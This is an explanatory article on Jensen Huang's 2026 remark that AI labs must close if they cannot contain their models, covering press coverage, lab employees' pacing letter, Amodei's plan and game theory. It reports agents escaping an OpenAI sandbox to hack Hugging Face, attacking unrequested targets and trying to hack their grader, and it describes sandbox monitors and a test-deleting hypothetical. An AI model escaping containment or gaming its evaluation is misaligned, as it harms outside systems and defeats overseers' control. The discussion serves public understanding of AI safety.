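# Jensen Huang's statement that AI labs must shut down if their models cannot be contained

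## What Huang said and what he was answering

On 23 September 2026 Jensen Huang, then chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, said that if AI companies have no way of containing their own experiments, "we have to shut the labs down". He was talking to the journalist Ezra Klein on *The Ezra Klein Show*, a podcast from the opinion section of The New York Times, at Nvidia's headquarters in Santa Clara, California. The remark seemed surprising because Nvidia's processors are central to the systems that train and run the largest AI models, and Huang had spent much of that month telling audiences that fears of an AI catastrophe had no scientific basis. On 12 November 2026 Nvidia announced that he had resigned as president, chief executive and board member, effective immediately.

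Huang said AI labs should shut down if they have no way to contain their experiments. TechSpot's *Jensen Huang says AI labs that can't control their systems should shut* quotes him at length. Describing what he called "the alternative", he imagined the labs saying: "There is no way to contain our experiments, there's just no way". In that case, a model under test "will get out, and it will damage the world". If that is what the labs say, he went on, "then I think the answer is that we have to shut the labs down". He argued that the harm to humanity would be too great, and so would the liability, which he thought could be civil or criminal.

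### Labs, agents and sandboxes

In this debate, a lab is a company that trains the most capable AI models, called frontier models, or the research part of such a company. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the usual examples. Labs test these models before any customer uses them, and Huang calls those tests "experiments".

Many of the tests now involve agents, which are AI models set up to pursue a task over many steps using tools, networks and accounts. TechSpot points out that agents can write and run code, interact with websites and carry out tasks across different systems. An agent that goes wrong may therefore already have acted, whereas a person still has to read and act on a chatbot's bad answer.

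Testers therefore put agents in a sandbox, a closed computing environment whose restrictions should keep software from reaching other systems. *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has emerged as the biggest foil to AI* (Hong, 2026) describes the sandbox in a safety platform that Nvidia released five days after the interview. One component, OpenShell, limits the files, tools, networks and credentials (passwords and access keys) that an agent can use. Another, Sentry, runs outside the agent's environment on separate Nvidia hardware and monitors what the agent does. By Nvidia's account, Sentry can stop an agent within milliseconds if it tries to cross the boundary. The sandbox is meant to contain the model, so that nothing it does during the test affects anything outside the test environment.

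Alignment, unlike containment, means getting a model to pursue what its developers intend, by means they would accept. Suppose a programmer asks an agent to make a faulty program pass its tests. The agent can repair the program or delete the tests. Both meet the stated goal, but the programmer wanted only the repair. Alignment work tries to make the agent repair the program, while containment limits the damage if it deletes the tests instead. A lab with perfect containment could study a badly aligned model without endangering anyone outside, which is why so much of the argument over Huang's remark is about whether labs can contain their models.

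### The exchange with Klein

Klein brought up a test at OpenAI in which agents had broken out of their sandbox and hacked into Hugging Face, an AI model hosting platform that Nvidia now owns. Many people had taken this as a warning that AI was slipping out of control. *黄仁勋最新访谈* (冷眸, 2026), a long Chinese account of the interview, covers the conversation from that point.

Huang began by saying that an agent is software with an objective function, a measure of its performance that it tries to maximise. It makes a plan to do this. Miranda (2026) reports in *El jefe de NVIDIA no se anda con rodeos* that Huang then said such software looks for the most direct path to its goal, whether or not its makers had that path in mind. Huang was also not alarmed that several agents had worked together in the episode, since programmers have been making separate processes cooperate for decades.

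Huang did accept that something had gone wrong, and he attributed it to two engineering faults. According to *'Don't ship the product'* (Dina, 2026), the first was containment, because testers need to isolate and sandbox agents properly. The second was alignment, which Huang described as telling software which ways of reaching its objective are off limits. This is narrower than the usual notion of alignment, which also includes the harder problem of getting a trained model to comply when a forbidden route would score better.

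Klein raised the possibility that the labs do not know how to align their models. Huang replied, "If your product is not ready to ship, don't ship the product." He compared this to self-driving cars, saying a company that cannot train and align a vehicle to meet safety standards should keep it off the market.

Klein then reminded him that OpenAI had never released the system in question. It was still an experiment.

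"Don't ship" protects people only if the danger starts when a company releases a product to its customers. A car maker that keeps a bad prototype on the test track protects the public only as long as the car stays there. At OpenAI the harm came during testing, before any release. *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company had seen models leaving their sandbox in late May and let the evaluation run. OpenAI's own account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), accordingly deals with its sandboxing and the safeguards on its internal evaluations.

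So Huang had to apply his rule earlier, to testing a model rather than releasing it, and his answer had two parts. If a lab knows what went wrong, it should find the root cause, work out a remedy and change its procedures so that the fault does not recur. This is ordinary engineering, and the lab stays open. The second part was his statement that labs must shut down if their models cannot be contained. It follows from the same principle as "don't ship". If testing is itself dangerous and there is no safe way to do it, the lab should not test. A lab cannot develop a model that it may never run, so it would have to close.

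Some labs may fall between these two cases. A lab may understand how its agents got out but not yet have a reliable fix, or it may believe that containment is possible but not have achieved it. Two of Huang's remarks come close to addressing whether such a lab should keep testing in the meantime, but neither answers the question. In the account by 冷眸, he said that the pressing tasks are containment and isolation, and that a system should not reach the outside world before it is ready to interact with it. Another Chinese report of the interview, 董's *黄仁勋：AI“末日论”太过火，安全问题可以靠工程解决*, centres on his remark that companies that think they have lost control should release nothing until they have regained it. That remark is again about release, not testing.

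### How the press reported it

Dina (2026), in *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%*, recounts that Huang advised companies to pause or pace their work if they felt out of control, then told CBS News some weeks later that there was no chance of AI ending the world by 2030. Dina took the second statement as a hardening of his position. The two are compatible, strictly speaking, since a person can think a danger unreal and still hold that anyone who believes in it should stop. The Klein interview contained material for both positions, so reporters could draw very different headlines from it.

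*Enough predictions* (Scribner, 2026), the Axios story, focused on Huang's attack on pessimists. It centred on his answer about Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who had put the chance of AI causing societal collapse at 10 to 20 per cent. Huang said the 10 per cent figure was "not grounded on science". Scribner added that Hinton had described estimates of this kind as a "wild guess". The article left out Huang's statement that AI labs must shut down if their models cannot be contained.

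Semafor also ran a headline about Huang dismissing fears, on a day when the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic were warning the United Nations about the risks of AI. The article did include his statement about shutting down. Ruberry (2026), in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang dismisses AI fears as ‘distraction’*, gives the condition as labs insisting that "their products can't be controlled". This correctly makes the condition about what the labs claim about themselves, but "products" is less accurate. Huang was talking about experiments by then, and only because Klein had pointed out that there was no product.

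Other outlets led with the closing of labs, but each changed Huang's statement. The headline of Roach (2026), *Nvidia CEO says 'we have to shut the labs down'*, continues "if AI experiments are unsafe", which is a much easier condition to meet. Plenty of experiments are unsafe as first designed and can be fixed by better design, whereas Huang reserved closure for the case in which no better design exists. TechSpot applied closure to labs that "can't control their systems", which would include a single careless lab even if its competitors had solved the problem. Miranda's publisher, the Spanish-language technology site Hipertextual, used a browser-tab title saying that OpenAI must close if it does not control its agents, though the sentence that Miranda quotes further down names no company. In Hungary, PCWPlus' *Az Nvidia szerint most éppen be kell zárni az AI-laborokat* attributed the view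 to Nvidia, as if it were corporate policy.

None of these outlets invented anything, and every one that led with closure kept an "if" or its equivalent, but they left out much of what Huang had included in that condition. By early October the dismissive reading was more or less established. In Fortune, Hong cast him as the leading opponent of "doomerism", a mocking name for the belief that AI will probably bring catastrophe, but also reported that he called safety "paramount" and wanted development to go no faster than it should. Hong also noted Nvidia's commercial interest. Full-speed AI development sells its chips, and so would a shift towards guarding against rogue agents.

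### What the sentence leaves open

Huang did not say that the models cannot be contained, and everything else he said suggests he thinks they can. He described the Hugging Face intrusion as a fault that engineers can trace and repair, and Miranda describes him as confident that the AI companies would do so. Three weeks later, on a tour of Europe, he said that agents can be contained and that the technology is "completely in our control", according to *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang wants ‘no incidents’ of AI cybersecurity* (Nolan, 2026). It is therefore a mistake to quote him as wanting the labs closed.

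The remark is better read as a challenge to companies that call their technology dangerous but keep building it. On this reading, they should get on with their experiments if they can contain them and stop if they cannot. The challenge is effective, but its wording makes it easy for labs to avoid. The condition is met only if a lab is prepared to say something absolute: there is no way, there is just no way. A lab could have repeated escapes and still honestly decline to say that, because each escape has a cause that suggests a repair. Huang's sentence sets no number of failures or degree of harm at which the promise of a repair is no longer good enough.

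It is also unclear who "we" are. In the first half of the sentence, "we" means the labs, whose imagined spokesman talks about "our experiments". By the end, Huang is giving his own opinion and "we" shut down "the labs", which suggests somebody outside them, perhaps the public or the government. Other parts of the interview suggest the companies themselves. When Klein cited a letter in which more than 1,300 lab employees described intense pressure on each company not to slow down alone, Huang answered that these are "companies with agency". Asked later what should happen if a company can no longer control the technology it is developing, he promised, according to 冷眸, that Nvidia would close itself if it were ever out of control. He also mentioned shareholders and criminal liability, which would involve investors, prosecutors and courts. 董 reports him as saying that Nvidia would not supply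 computing power to systems that leave people out of the evaluation. This gives a chip supplier some part to play, although the condition is about human oversight, not escape.

Huang did not say whether a lab's directors, a government or a court should shut it down. Directors can vote to close a research division, while a government would need a law that lets it order a company to stop, and a court would need somebody to bring a case. He also did not say whether one lab's failure to contain its models would close only that lab or all of them, or whether a lab could reopen once its engineers had found a way to contain its models.

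## Huang's case: control is the company's own duty

Huang never set out his reasons in one place. He gave them in pieces, over several interviews, and together they make a better argument than the single sentence about shutting the labs. At its strongest it goes like this:

1. An AI model, agents included, is software that pursues an objective its makers set.
2. When such software does harm, the harm has a cause, and engineers can find the cause and remove it.
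3. Nobody forces a company to launch a product, or to run a test, that it believes to be unsafe.
4. A company answers for the harm it does, in the civil courts and possibly in the criminal ones.
5. Therefore a company must either keep what it builds under control or stop building it.

The claims about software and its faults are meant to show that control is possible, and those about freedom and liability show whose job it is. The conclusion does not need all four. If engineers could not remove the cause of some failure, the company would still be free not to run the system and would still be liable for the damage, so it would still have to stop. But Huang could no longer be confident that no lab will ever be in that position.

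Huang uses the point that AI is software to deny labs an excuse. In 冷眸's account of the Klein interview, he objected to calling agents "relentless", because persistence requires will, which a program lacks. He said programmers have talked for decades about spawning processes, killing them and putting them to sleep, and nobody mistook the processes for people. On this view, a lab can't blame an escaped agent as if it were an adversary with its own plans, because the agent is code pursuing a goal that someone at the lab specified badly.

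That is a fair argument about blame. It is a weaker argument about danger, because a program can search a sandbox for holes without having a will, and it can keep searching without rest. The objective a trained model ends up pursuing can also differ from the one its developers set. Developers choose what to reward in training, but they have to test the model to find out what it learned.

TechSpot quotes Huang saying that holding back an unsafe product is "completely in my ability", and that he cannot believe some 400 million Americans are pushing the labs to release unreliable things. He was talking about launches, and his conclusion has to cover tests too, but the argument extends easily to them because no customer is waiting for any particular experiment. He responded to calls for new rules by saying that there are already plenty of laws. "Apply it," he said. According to Dina, it was also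 new to him that chief executives should want exemptions from antitrust or product liability law in order to slow down.

### The comparison with chip design

The most concrete part of Huang's case comes from chip design. He told Klein that Nvidia puts about 80 per cent of its effort into verification and 20 per cent into design, while most AI labs put 80 per cent into capability. Chip engineers verify a circuit by simulating it before it is made and comparing its behaviour with a written specification, because they cannot rewire a finished chip.

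Huang did not treat the way the labs had divided their resources as a scandal. In 冷眸's account, the labs were trying for more than a decade to make AI useful at all, so they put nearly all their researchers and computing power into capability. Now that people use the products, faults turn up as they do in any product, and the labs have to change from research organisations into engineering companies. Dina reports that Huang expects this split to reverse, and that the computing power used for evaluation could grow tenfold.

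Computing power can illustrate what a flip would involve, though Huang spoke of effort. A lab with 100 units of computing power might use 80 for capability and 20 for verification. To reach Nvidia's proportions, it could drastically slow capability work by cutting it to 20 units and moving the other 60 to verification. Or it could keep capability at 80 and raise verification sixteenfold to 320, which would take four times as many chips in all. With the tenfold growth that Huang mentioned, verification would rise to 200 units, and capability work would still have to drop to 50 to keep the ratio. The flip would therefore require pacing, buying many more processors, or probably some of each.

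The comparison has two weaknesses. First, a chip has a specification of what the circuit should do with each input, and engineers can check the design against it. Nobody has written one for a general-purpose agent, which has to deal with situations its developers never thought of. Second, an evaluation can show only that the agent behaved well in the cases tested.

The other weakness matters more for containment. Testing an agent can itself do harm because the agent is actually running, often with tools and a network nearby, whereas a chip under verification is a simulation whose bugs hurt nobody. If one evaluation in ten thousand ends in an escape, running ten times as many evaluations will produce ten times as many escapes. A lab that followed Huang's advice on verification before fixing its sandboxes could therefore cause more escapes, though he did name containment as the first fault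 in the OpenAI episode.

### Self-improvement, auditors and the pledge to close

Recursive self-improvement is the use of AI to build better AI, which then helps to build even better AI. Many people who fear losing control of AI fear this most. Huang told Klein that computing has always advanced this way, with software helping to design a computer that runs better software, which then helps to design the next computer. An agent does something similar when it carries out a task, reviews what it did, tries other approaches and saves the best one as a skill. Developers can train the next model on what it saved.

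He gave a more technical version on 14 September at the All-In Summit, a conference run by the hosts of a technology podcast. *黄仁勋发声* (龙玥, 2026) reports that he broke self-improvement down into familiar techniques, including reinforcement learning (training by reward) and synthetic data (training material generated by a model). He also mentioned low-rank adaptation, in which engineers train a small set of added numbers and leave the original model unchanged. He thought people had weaponised the term to suggest that the technology was spiralling out of control. He said a company can do all this internally as long as it evaluates and tests the result before release and makes sure that nothing has got worse.

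Huang's history is accurate, and it is a reason not to treat self-improvement as magic, but it does not show that engineers will keep up. In the older loop, people designed each new machine over months or years and could inspect it before using it to design another. Huang conceded to Klein that the loop now runs faster. His safeguard again applies at release, but a model that helps improve its successor is already in use inside the lab.

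Huang's support for third-party audits addresses a different weakness in his argument. Freedom not to launch protects the public only if the company can tell that its product is unsafe, and a company with a launch date is a poor judge of that. At All-In, according to 虎嗅网's *黄仁勋最新Allin现场对话录，揭秘 AI 时代的权力图谱与生存法则* (2026), Huang proposed independent assessors modeled on financial auditors. He told Klein much the same, and it is one of the points on which he agrees with the lab employees' letter. But the comparison with finance implies more regulation than he may want. Listed companies submit to auditors because the law requires it, and a lab without that requirement could skip the audit in a bad year.

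Huang applied the rule to his own company, promising that Nvidia would close if it were ever out of control. The promise is consistent with his argument, but Nvidia risked little by making it. The company does train models, including one for self-driving cars and one for designing proteins, but most of its business is hardware, and a faulty processor cannot escape and attack a website.

### From "complete nonsense" to "no incidents"

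Huang had been speaking about AI risk since the summer, and his tone varied enough that people have accused him of shifting his position. In July he gave an interview in Fort Worth, Texas, at the opening of a factory where the Taiwanese manufacturer Wistron makes AI systems for Nvidia. Axios' *Jensen Huang is AI's anti-doom evangelist* quotes him calling it "complete nonsense" that AI will end humanity or destroy half of American jobs. He urged policymakers to listen to more than "one or two" chief executives and said some companies hoped for regulations "to their advantage".

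In the week of 10 September, Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and warned publicly that AI could soon destroy humanity. Huang then told a Goldman Sachs conference that the cybersecurity industry was talking up the danger because it had products to launch. Axios' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang* reports that he asked, "What better way to create demand than to create a problem?"

Four days later, at All-In, he was more careful. He called the forecasts of extinction invented and irresponsible, but also said that safety was crucial and that people must take any whistleblower seriously. According to The Straits Times' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang puts Trump on speakerphone while downplaying AI risks* (2026), he admired Coxon's courage but complained that the panic created a false choice. According to 虎嗅网's transcript, he then said that companies that felt they had lost control could voluntarily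 pause or control the pace. Dina's headline dates this advice to August, but the article itself links it to All-In, where the transcript also places it.

The sources also disagree about how Huang responded when President Trump telephoned him on stage at All-In and called the fear of AI a hoax. Stanciuc (2026) writes in *Trump phoned Jensen Huang onstage at the All-In Summit* that Huang agreed. Dina, writing for the same outlet four days later, says that he did not adopt the word "hoax". 龙玥 reports that after the call Huang praised Trump for seeing through the hoax and said that this took courage. This account is the most specific of the three, so Huang probably did go along with the word, at least in the moment.

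On 17 September, at a summit in Scotland convened by King Charles, Huang gave leaders the advice he would repeat to Klein: "If it's not ready, just hold it back". Betz (2026), in *Nvidia CEO draws line on AI safety after alarming incidents*, notes that he forecast a doubling of chip sales at the same event. In the CBS excerpt, which came out a day later, he put the chance of AI ending the world by 2030 at zero. He also said that the industry should go as fast as it can, irrespective of anyone else, and that it would never ship products before they are ready.

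The Klein interview followed on 23 September, and in mid-October Huang was in London. He told Fortune that AI was "completely in our control". He also said that he was willing to accept "no incidents of cybersecurity", as Nolan reports, whereas Sam Altman of OpenAI had said that the world may have to put up with some bad things in return for AI's benefits. Huang added that people who believe AI will end civilisation "really ought to stop working on it". On the same trip he said that he would stop supplying any customer who was building unsafe AI. The Straits Times' *Nvidia CEO says he would cut off buyers who build unsafe AI* (2026) also reports that Nvidia would give 250 million US dollars over five years to British AI safety research.

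Most of Huang's position is consistent. From July onwards he denied that AI would bring catastrophe, and from mid-September he also told companies without control to hold back. Dina regards going as fast as possible as the opposite of pacing, and the contrast is sharper than Dina's article suggests, because All-In and the CBS excerpt were only four days apart, not weeks. But Huang can want the industry to work quickly towards a finished product and still want it to wait until the product is finished. His view of other people's motives changed more. In July and on 10 September he suggested that people who raised the alarm benefited from it. By October he was treating the believers as sincere and asking why they had not quit.

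Huang's estimate of zero is inconsistent with his complaint that no science or research supported Geoffrey Hinton's 10 per cent, because he has cited none for zero either. Somebody who thinks the evidence is too thin for an estimate should decline to give one, and zero is as confident as an estimate can be. Perhaps he meant it loosely, as people do when they say there is no chance of rain. As Dina points out, the labs themselves publish risk estimates and capability thresholds, which people use when they are unsure.

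"Completely in our control" has a similar problem. In the same London interview, Huang said the labs could have avoided every incident so far with stronger containment and monitoring. If so, the technology was controllable, which is reassuring, but the labs were not controlling it.

### What Nvidia stands to gain

Nvidia is a major supplier and partner to OpenAI and Anthropic. Axios pointed out in September that the more AI grows, and the fewer restrictions governments place on it, the more chips Huang can sell.

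In October Huang told the investment podcast BG2 that frontier labs made up 25 to 30 per cent of the demand for computing that Nvidia serves. *黄仁勋回应AI泡沫质疑* (砺石, 2026) gives his breakdown. Nvidia supplies five or six such labs, including Anthropic, which became a customer only this year. About a third of demand comes from older kinds of computing, such as physical simulation and fraud detection, and Huang said this part would grow by 30 to 40 per cent a year even if no AI lab existed. Another third comes from start-ups and newer cloud companies. On these figures, closing the labs would hurt Nvidia badly but not ruin it. But Huang was answering investors who feared that Nvidia depended too much on OpenAI and Anthropic, so he had good reason to make the labs' share look modest.

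Nvidia also invests in its own customers. Critics call this circular, because the customers can spend the money on Nvidia's chips. Huang replied at the Goldman Sachs conference that "we put in one, and a hundred comes back in", which got a laugh but did not really answer the criticism. Nvidia's investments include Mistral, a French developer that trained its latest large model on 4,000 Nvidia processors.

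Mistral releases open models, whose weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) anyone can download and run. Huang promotes such models almost everywhere he goes. At All-In he compared closed models to bottled water and open ones to free water, and said that 80 per cent of AI start-ups use open models. Nolan notes that this suits Nvidia because open models lower costs for the companies that build with them, while the spending on hardware still goes to the chip maker. Nvidia now also owns Hugging Face, a main channel for distributing open models. So when Huang told Klein that OpenAI had failed at containment, he was criticising a customer for breaking into a company Nvidia now owns.

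Open models are also hard to reconcile with his argument. A company can correct or withdraw a closed model, but once it publishes a model's weights, it cannot recall them or stop others from retraining the model. If control is the company's duty, publishing the weights deliberately gives up much of that control. Huang could reply that developers should test open models more thoroughly before release, and that whoever runs the model takes over the duty. But shifting the duty from a few large labs to thousands of users would make it much harder to enforce.

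Nvidia released its own safety platform, which includes OpenShell and Sentry, eighteen days after Huang accused the cybersecurity industry of creating a problem to sell a product. According to SmokingJoe's (2026) *Jensen Huang*, a forum post summarising a television interview, Huang compared the two tools to a force field around an agent.

Huang's remark about cybersecurity firms is not a good argument, and if it were, it would also count against Nvidia. A firm can profit from selling protection against a real threat. A speaker's interests help a listener decide how far to trust claims that the listener cannot check. They don't affect whether a conclusion follows from its premises, or whether premises that anyone can examine are true. Whether a company is free not to launch depends on law and competition, and the answer would be the same if Hinton had raised the question.

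The blogger thezvi, writing about an earlier interview in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang*, warned that Huang was "doubtless talking his agenda and book" and treated him as an unreliable narrator. That caution is sensible for the claims that rest on Huang's word: the 80 per cent that Nvidia spends on verification, the labs' share of demand, and the assurance that everything is under control. Erik Gordon, a business professor at the University of Michigan, told Axios that Huang is promoting his own interests but is also "genuinely a techno-optimist". Huang's remark about closing the labs deserves more credit than his assurances, since Nvidia would lose large customers if anyone acted on it.

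### Whether the repair comes in time

The premise about faults needs the most testing. Every failure has a cause, but Huang's argument holds only if engineers can find that cause and remove it before the same fault, or a related one, does serious damage.

Huang's best evidence is the web browser. He told Fortune that in the early years of the consumer internet, clicking on a website could infect a computer with a virus. Browser makers responded by isolating each site from the rest of the machine, and he wants agents isolated in the same way. The example shows that containment can control a danger that once seemed to be part of the technology. But isolation came after years of infections, and browser makers still patch holes in it. Learning from failures was acceptable because one infected computer was a small loss, but it is incompatible with a standard of no incidents.

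The websites were not improving as fast as AI models, either. Finding a root cause and changing the procedure removes a fault that has already appeared. If the next model is more capable, it may find a way out that the last one missed, and the engineers then have to start again. This works well enough as long as people can recover from every failure. Huang's own figures on the pace are not encouraging. The labs put most of their effort into capability, and he told Klein that the loop of self-improvement is speeding up.

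OpenAI's case both supports and weakens Huang's argument. Engineers there had a warning in late May that they could have acted on, so the intrusion was avoidable, as Huang says. But they did not act on it in time, even though the lab was well funded and had some of the best engineers in the industry. Huang relies on companies to repair faults, so he has to account for how they behave under pressure.

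The premise can be saved if the lab stops running the system as soon as it sees a fault and starts again only when the repair has held up under testing. A slow repair then delays the lab and costs it money, but does not endanger anybody outside. Huang came close to saying this when he told companies that had lost control to release nothing until they regained it. A rule that covered experiments as well as releases would have stopped OpenAI's evaluation in May. It would also make labs pause fairly often, for weeks or months at a time, while competitors who had not noticed a fault, or had chosen to ignore one, carried on.

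## The labs' case: no company can slow down alone

A lab that pauses for weeks to repair a sandbox loses ground to its competitors, and it cannot make them wait. On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a short statement to the US government that raised this problem. Klein raised the statement with Huang when they spoke two months later.

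### What the employees asked for

The signatories' one request was that the US government support international work on technical and governance tools to "deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI development. This is the recursive self-improvement that Huang regards as a long-standing practice in computing. The signatories wrote that the leading companies believe they could be close to it. They did not claim to know how much it would speed up AI progress, but they saw a real risk that capabilities would grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the systems.

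If that happens, they argued, industry, government and society may need more time to deal with the new risks and strengthen oversight. But each company and each country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down unilaterally, and nobody yet has the tools to slow everyone down together. The signatories did not list those tools, which would presumably include a way for outsiders to tell how fast a lab is moving and a rule about what happens when it moves too fast.

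Stan (2026), in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, explicitly says that the signatories want the option to slow down later, in case the technology outruns the people building it. They are not calling for a slowdown now. A CNN report, which ABC7 ran as *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026), quoted the request accurately but misrepresented it in the headline. Huang's challenge was aimed at companies that think they have already lost control and carry on regardless. The signatories make the weaker claim that control may slip, and that it will then be too late to start designing a way to slow down, so they can hold this view and still work at a lab.

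Stan counted 1,134 names on the first day. The total on the statement's website later reached 1,171, and Dina reported that it had passed 1,300 by 23 September, when the Klein interview came out. The total therefore grew by about 15 per cent in eight weeks. The signatories chose themselves, so the count doesn't measure what share of lab employees agree.

The letter's senior signatories include Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and several of its co-founders; OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and chief research officer, Mark Chen; Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao; and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer, Jasjeet Sekhon. Anthropic and OpenAI also endorsed the letter as companies. Meta declined to comment to CNN, and Google did not immediately respond. On the day of the letter, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in a podcast that "we may have to pace the rate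 of AI development" so that society has time to adapt. OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face intrusion the week before.

People in these positions could slow down a good deal of research on their own, which lends some support to Huang's reply that these are "companies with agency". Some signatories addressed this in personal comments. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally" and that only coordination could slow the race. His colleague Shantanu Jain wrote that individual companies and countries by default have an interest in pushing ahead. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who is now chief scientist at the lab Thinking Machines, took a view closer to Huang's. He wanted the labs to start designing ways to coordinate voluntarily, before the government gets involved.

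### Amodei's plan

Six weeks later, Amodei went further than the letter he had signed, arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies must actually slow the rate at which they improve their models. He published the essay on Saturday 12 September. *'Pace the Frontier,' They Say. But Who Sets the Pace?* (Hendrix, 2026) described that week's "frenzy of headlines about AI safety" as hard to keep up with.

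Amodei wrote that two things had convinced him. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because models were helping to build their successors. The second was the Hugging Face intrusion. Huang attributed it to two engineering faults, but Amodei described a swarm of agents that attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack, sacrificed themselves for the group and tried to hack the software grading them. The damage was minimal, but he feared that within 6 to 12 months an equally misaligned and more capable swarm could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars' worth of damage. He gave no calculation to support those dates. He also thought it was a mistake to treat the episode as OpenAI's failure alone, since Anthropic and others had had similar, less severe incidents.

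He had seen little value in earlier calls for a pause. He wrote that the models of 2023 were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of stronger ones, and he compared pausing then to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. But today's models misbehave in ways worth studying. He believed researchers could greatly reduce the risk if they gained even a year or two before AI reached critical levels of capability and spent that time on alignment. Pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress".

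The plan has three steps:

1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier company gives an outside team ongoing access much like an employee's, so that the team can check the company's safety practices and report incidents.
2. **Democratic coordination.** Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. **Global coordination.** Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify compliance.

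Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators without waiting for anyone else, and Amodei called on governments to make the other frontier companies do the same. He placed limits on speed among the steps that depend on other companies or governments. This division makes sense if the labs are right about competition, because a lab can let inspectors in without slowing down much, but if it limits its speed, it falls behind unless its rivals accept the limit too. Amodei acknowledged this concern, writing that a coordinated strategy would give developers the time they need "without sacrificing commercial advantage" or the American lead in AI.

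That sentence invites suspicion. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepted Amodei's diagnosis that commercial incentives drive a race to the bottom, but pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow, had just had two profitable quarters in a row and was preparing to sell shares to the public. A slowdown that keeps every company in its current place suits the leader best. Still, Parekh (2026), in *‘All Together Now’ in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon’s ‘Blip 3.0’*, reported that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind had publicly agreed with Amodei by the same evening. Amodei's rivals therefore did not treat the proposal as a trick against them, though agreeing had not yet required them to give anything up.

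### Whether the labs asked for legal relief

Huang's sharpest criticism concerned the law. (Nvidia's board reinstated him as chief executive on 23 November, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *‘I can’t wait to get back to work’*.) According to 董, Huang was puzzled that companies should want exemptions from antitrust and product liability law in order to control their own pace. He said he objected to companies using their loss of control as a reason to escape responsibility, not to regulation itself.

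The part about antitrust has a basis, because antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors that limit competition, and a joint promise to improve products more slowly could count as one. Amodei wrote that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and will need government support. His outline of the plan does not name antitrust law, but that law is the obvious obstacle. By October the idea of an antitrust exemption had opponents. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called the request for one "a ruse" by the big AI companies.

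However, Huang misdescribed the purpose of the exemption, which is to let companies agree on a pace with their competitors. He is right that it would be absurd for a company to request one to control its own pace, since it doesn't need an exemption for that. There are still good reasons to refuse the exemption. Companies that may lawfully agree on how fast to improve their products might find it easier to agree on prices too, or on keeping newcomers out.

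Neither the employees' statement nor Amodei's outline of his three steps includes a request for relief from product liability. Huang named no executive who had asked for it, at least in the remark as 董 quotes it. Some executive may have done so, but such relief was not part of the central case for pacing and would work against it, because a company that need not pay for the harm it causes has less reason to slow down.

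"Exemption" is also a poor summary of what Amodei wanted from governments overall. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined binding legislation, with required risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, pacing, and speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. One could object, as Huang had suggested in July, that such rules would favour large companies that can afford to comply, but that is a different complaint from saying that the labs want an exemption.

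### Two labs and one decision

An example with invented numbers makes the labs' argument precise. Two equally strong labs, A and B, each decide whether to pause or continue. A higher number is better for the lab that gets it.

| | B pauses | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 1, B gets 4 |
| **A continues** | A gets 4, B gets 1 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

If B pauses, A gets 3 by pausing too and 4 by continuing, so it continues. If B continues, A gets 1 by pausing and 2 by continuing, so it still continues. B faces the same choice, so both labs continue and get 2 each, although both would prefer the 3 they would get by pausing together. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. It can arise even if nobody is reckless or greedy, and better intentions at one lab would not help much, since that lab would pause and end up with 1.

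Legal liability changes these payoffs. If a lab that continues faces an expected liability of L, which is the probability that it will have to pay multiplied by the amount, continuing brings 4 − L if the other lab pauses and 2 − L if it does not. Pausing still brings 3 or 1 respectively. Without liability, continuing was better by 1 in both cases, so once L exceeds 1, pausing is better whatever the other lab does. A 10 per cent chance of having to pay 5 gives an L of 0.5, and both labs continue. At a 30 per cent chance, L is 1.5, and both labs pause without communicating.

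Much of the disagreement between Huang and the labs is about the size of L. Huang talks as if it were large. Roach put his warning about civil and criminal liability for rogue agents in the headline, and a company that took the warning seriously would not need a treaty with its rivals before stopping. The labs talk as if L were well below 1, in which case a lab that pauses alone loses. The figure depends on what courts and prosecutors would do. The table also includes only the two labs. If an escaped agent damages a hospital's computers, the hospital's loss affects the labs' calculation only through L.

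The labs' remedy is an agreement, but permission to make one would not be enough. A lab that promised to pause and then secretly continued would get 4 instead of 3, so the agreement needs a penalty and a way to detect cheating. If inspectors catch half of all violations, the penalty has to be more than 2 to make cheating worse for a lab than pausing. This is why Amodei put embedded evaluators first and called them the key step for verifying any commitment to pace.

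Liability also works only on labs that a court can reach. Suppose L is 1.5 for lab A but zero for lab B, because B is in a country whose courts would not hold it responsible. A pauses and B continues, which leaves A with 1 and B with 4. The signatories had this problem in mind when they wrote about pressure on countries as well as companies, and it is Amodei's reason for wanting a global step. Huang's reliance on American law does not address the problem, though an agreement among American labs would have the same weakness.

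Karpf's objection would change the numbers in the table. The table treats the labs as equals, but a joint pause may be worth less to a lab that is behind, because that lab gives up its chance to catch up. If pausing together is worth only 1.5 to the weaker lab, it would rather race and get 2. A government could force that lab to join a pause, but an appeal to common interest would not persuade it.

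### Launching and research

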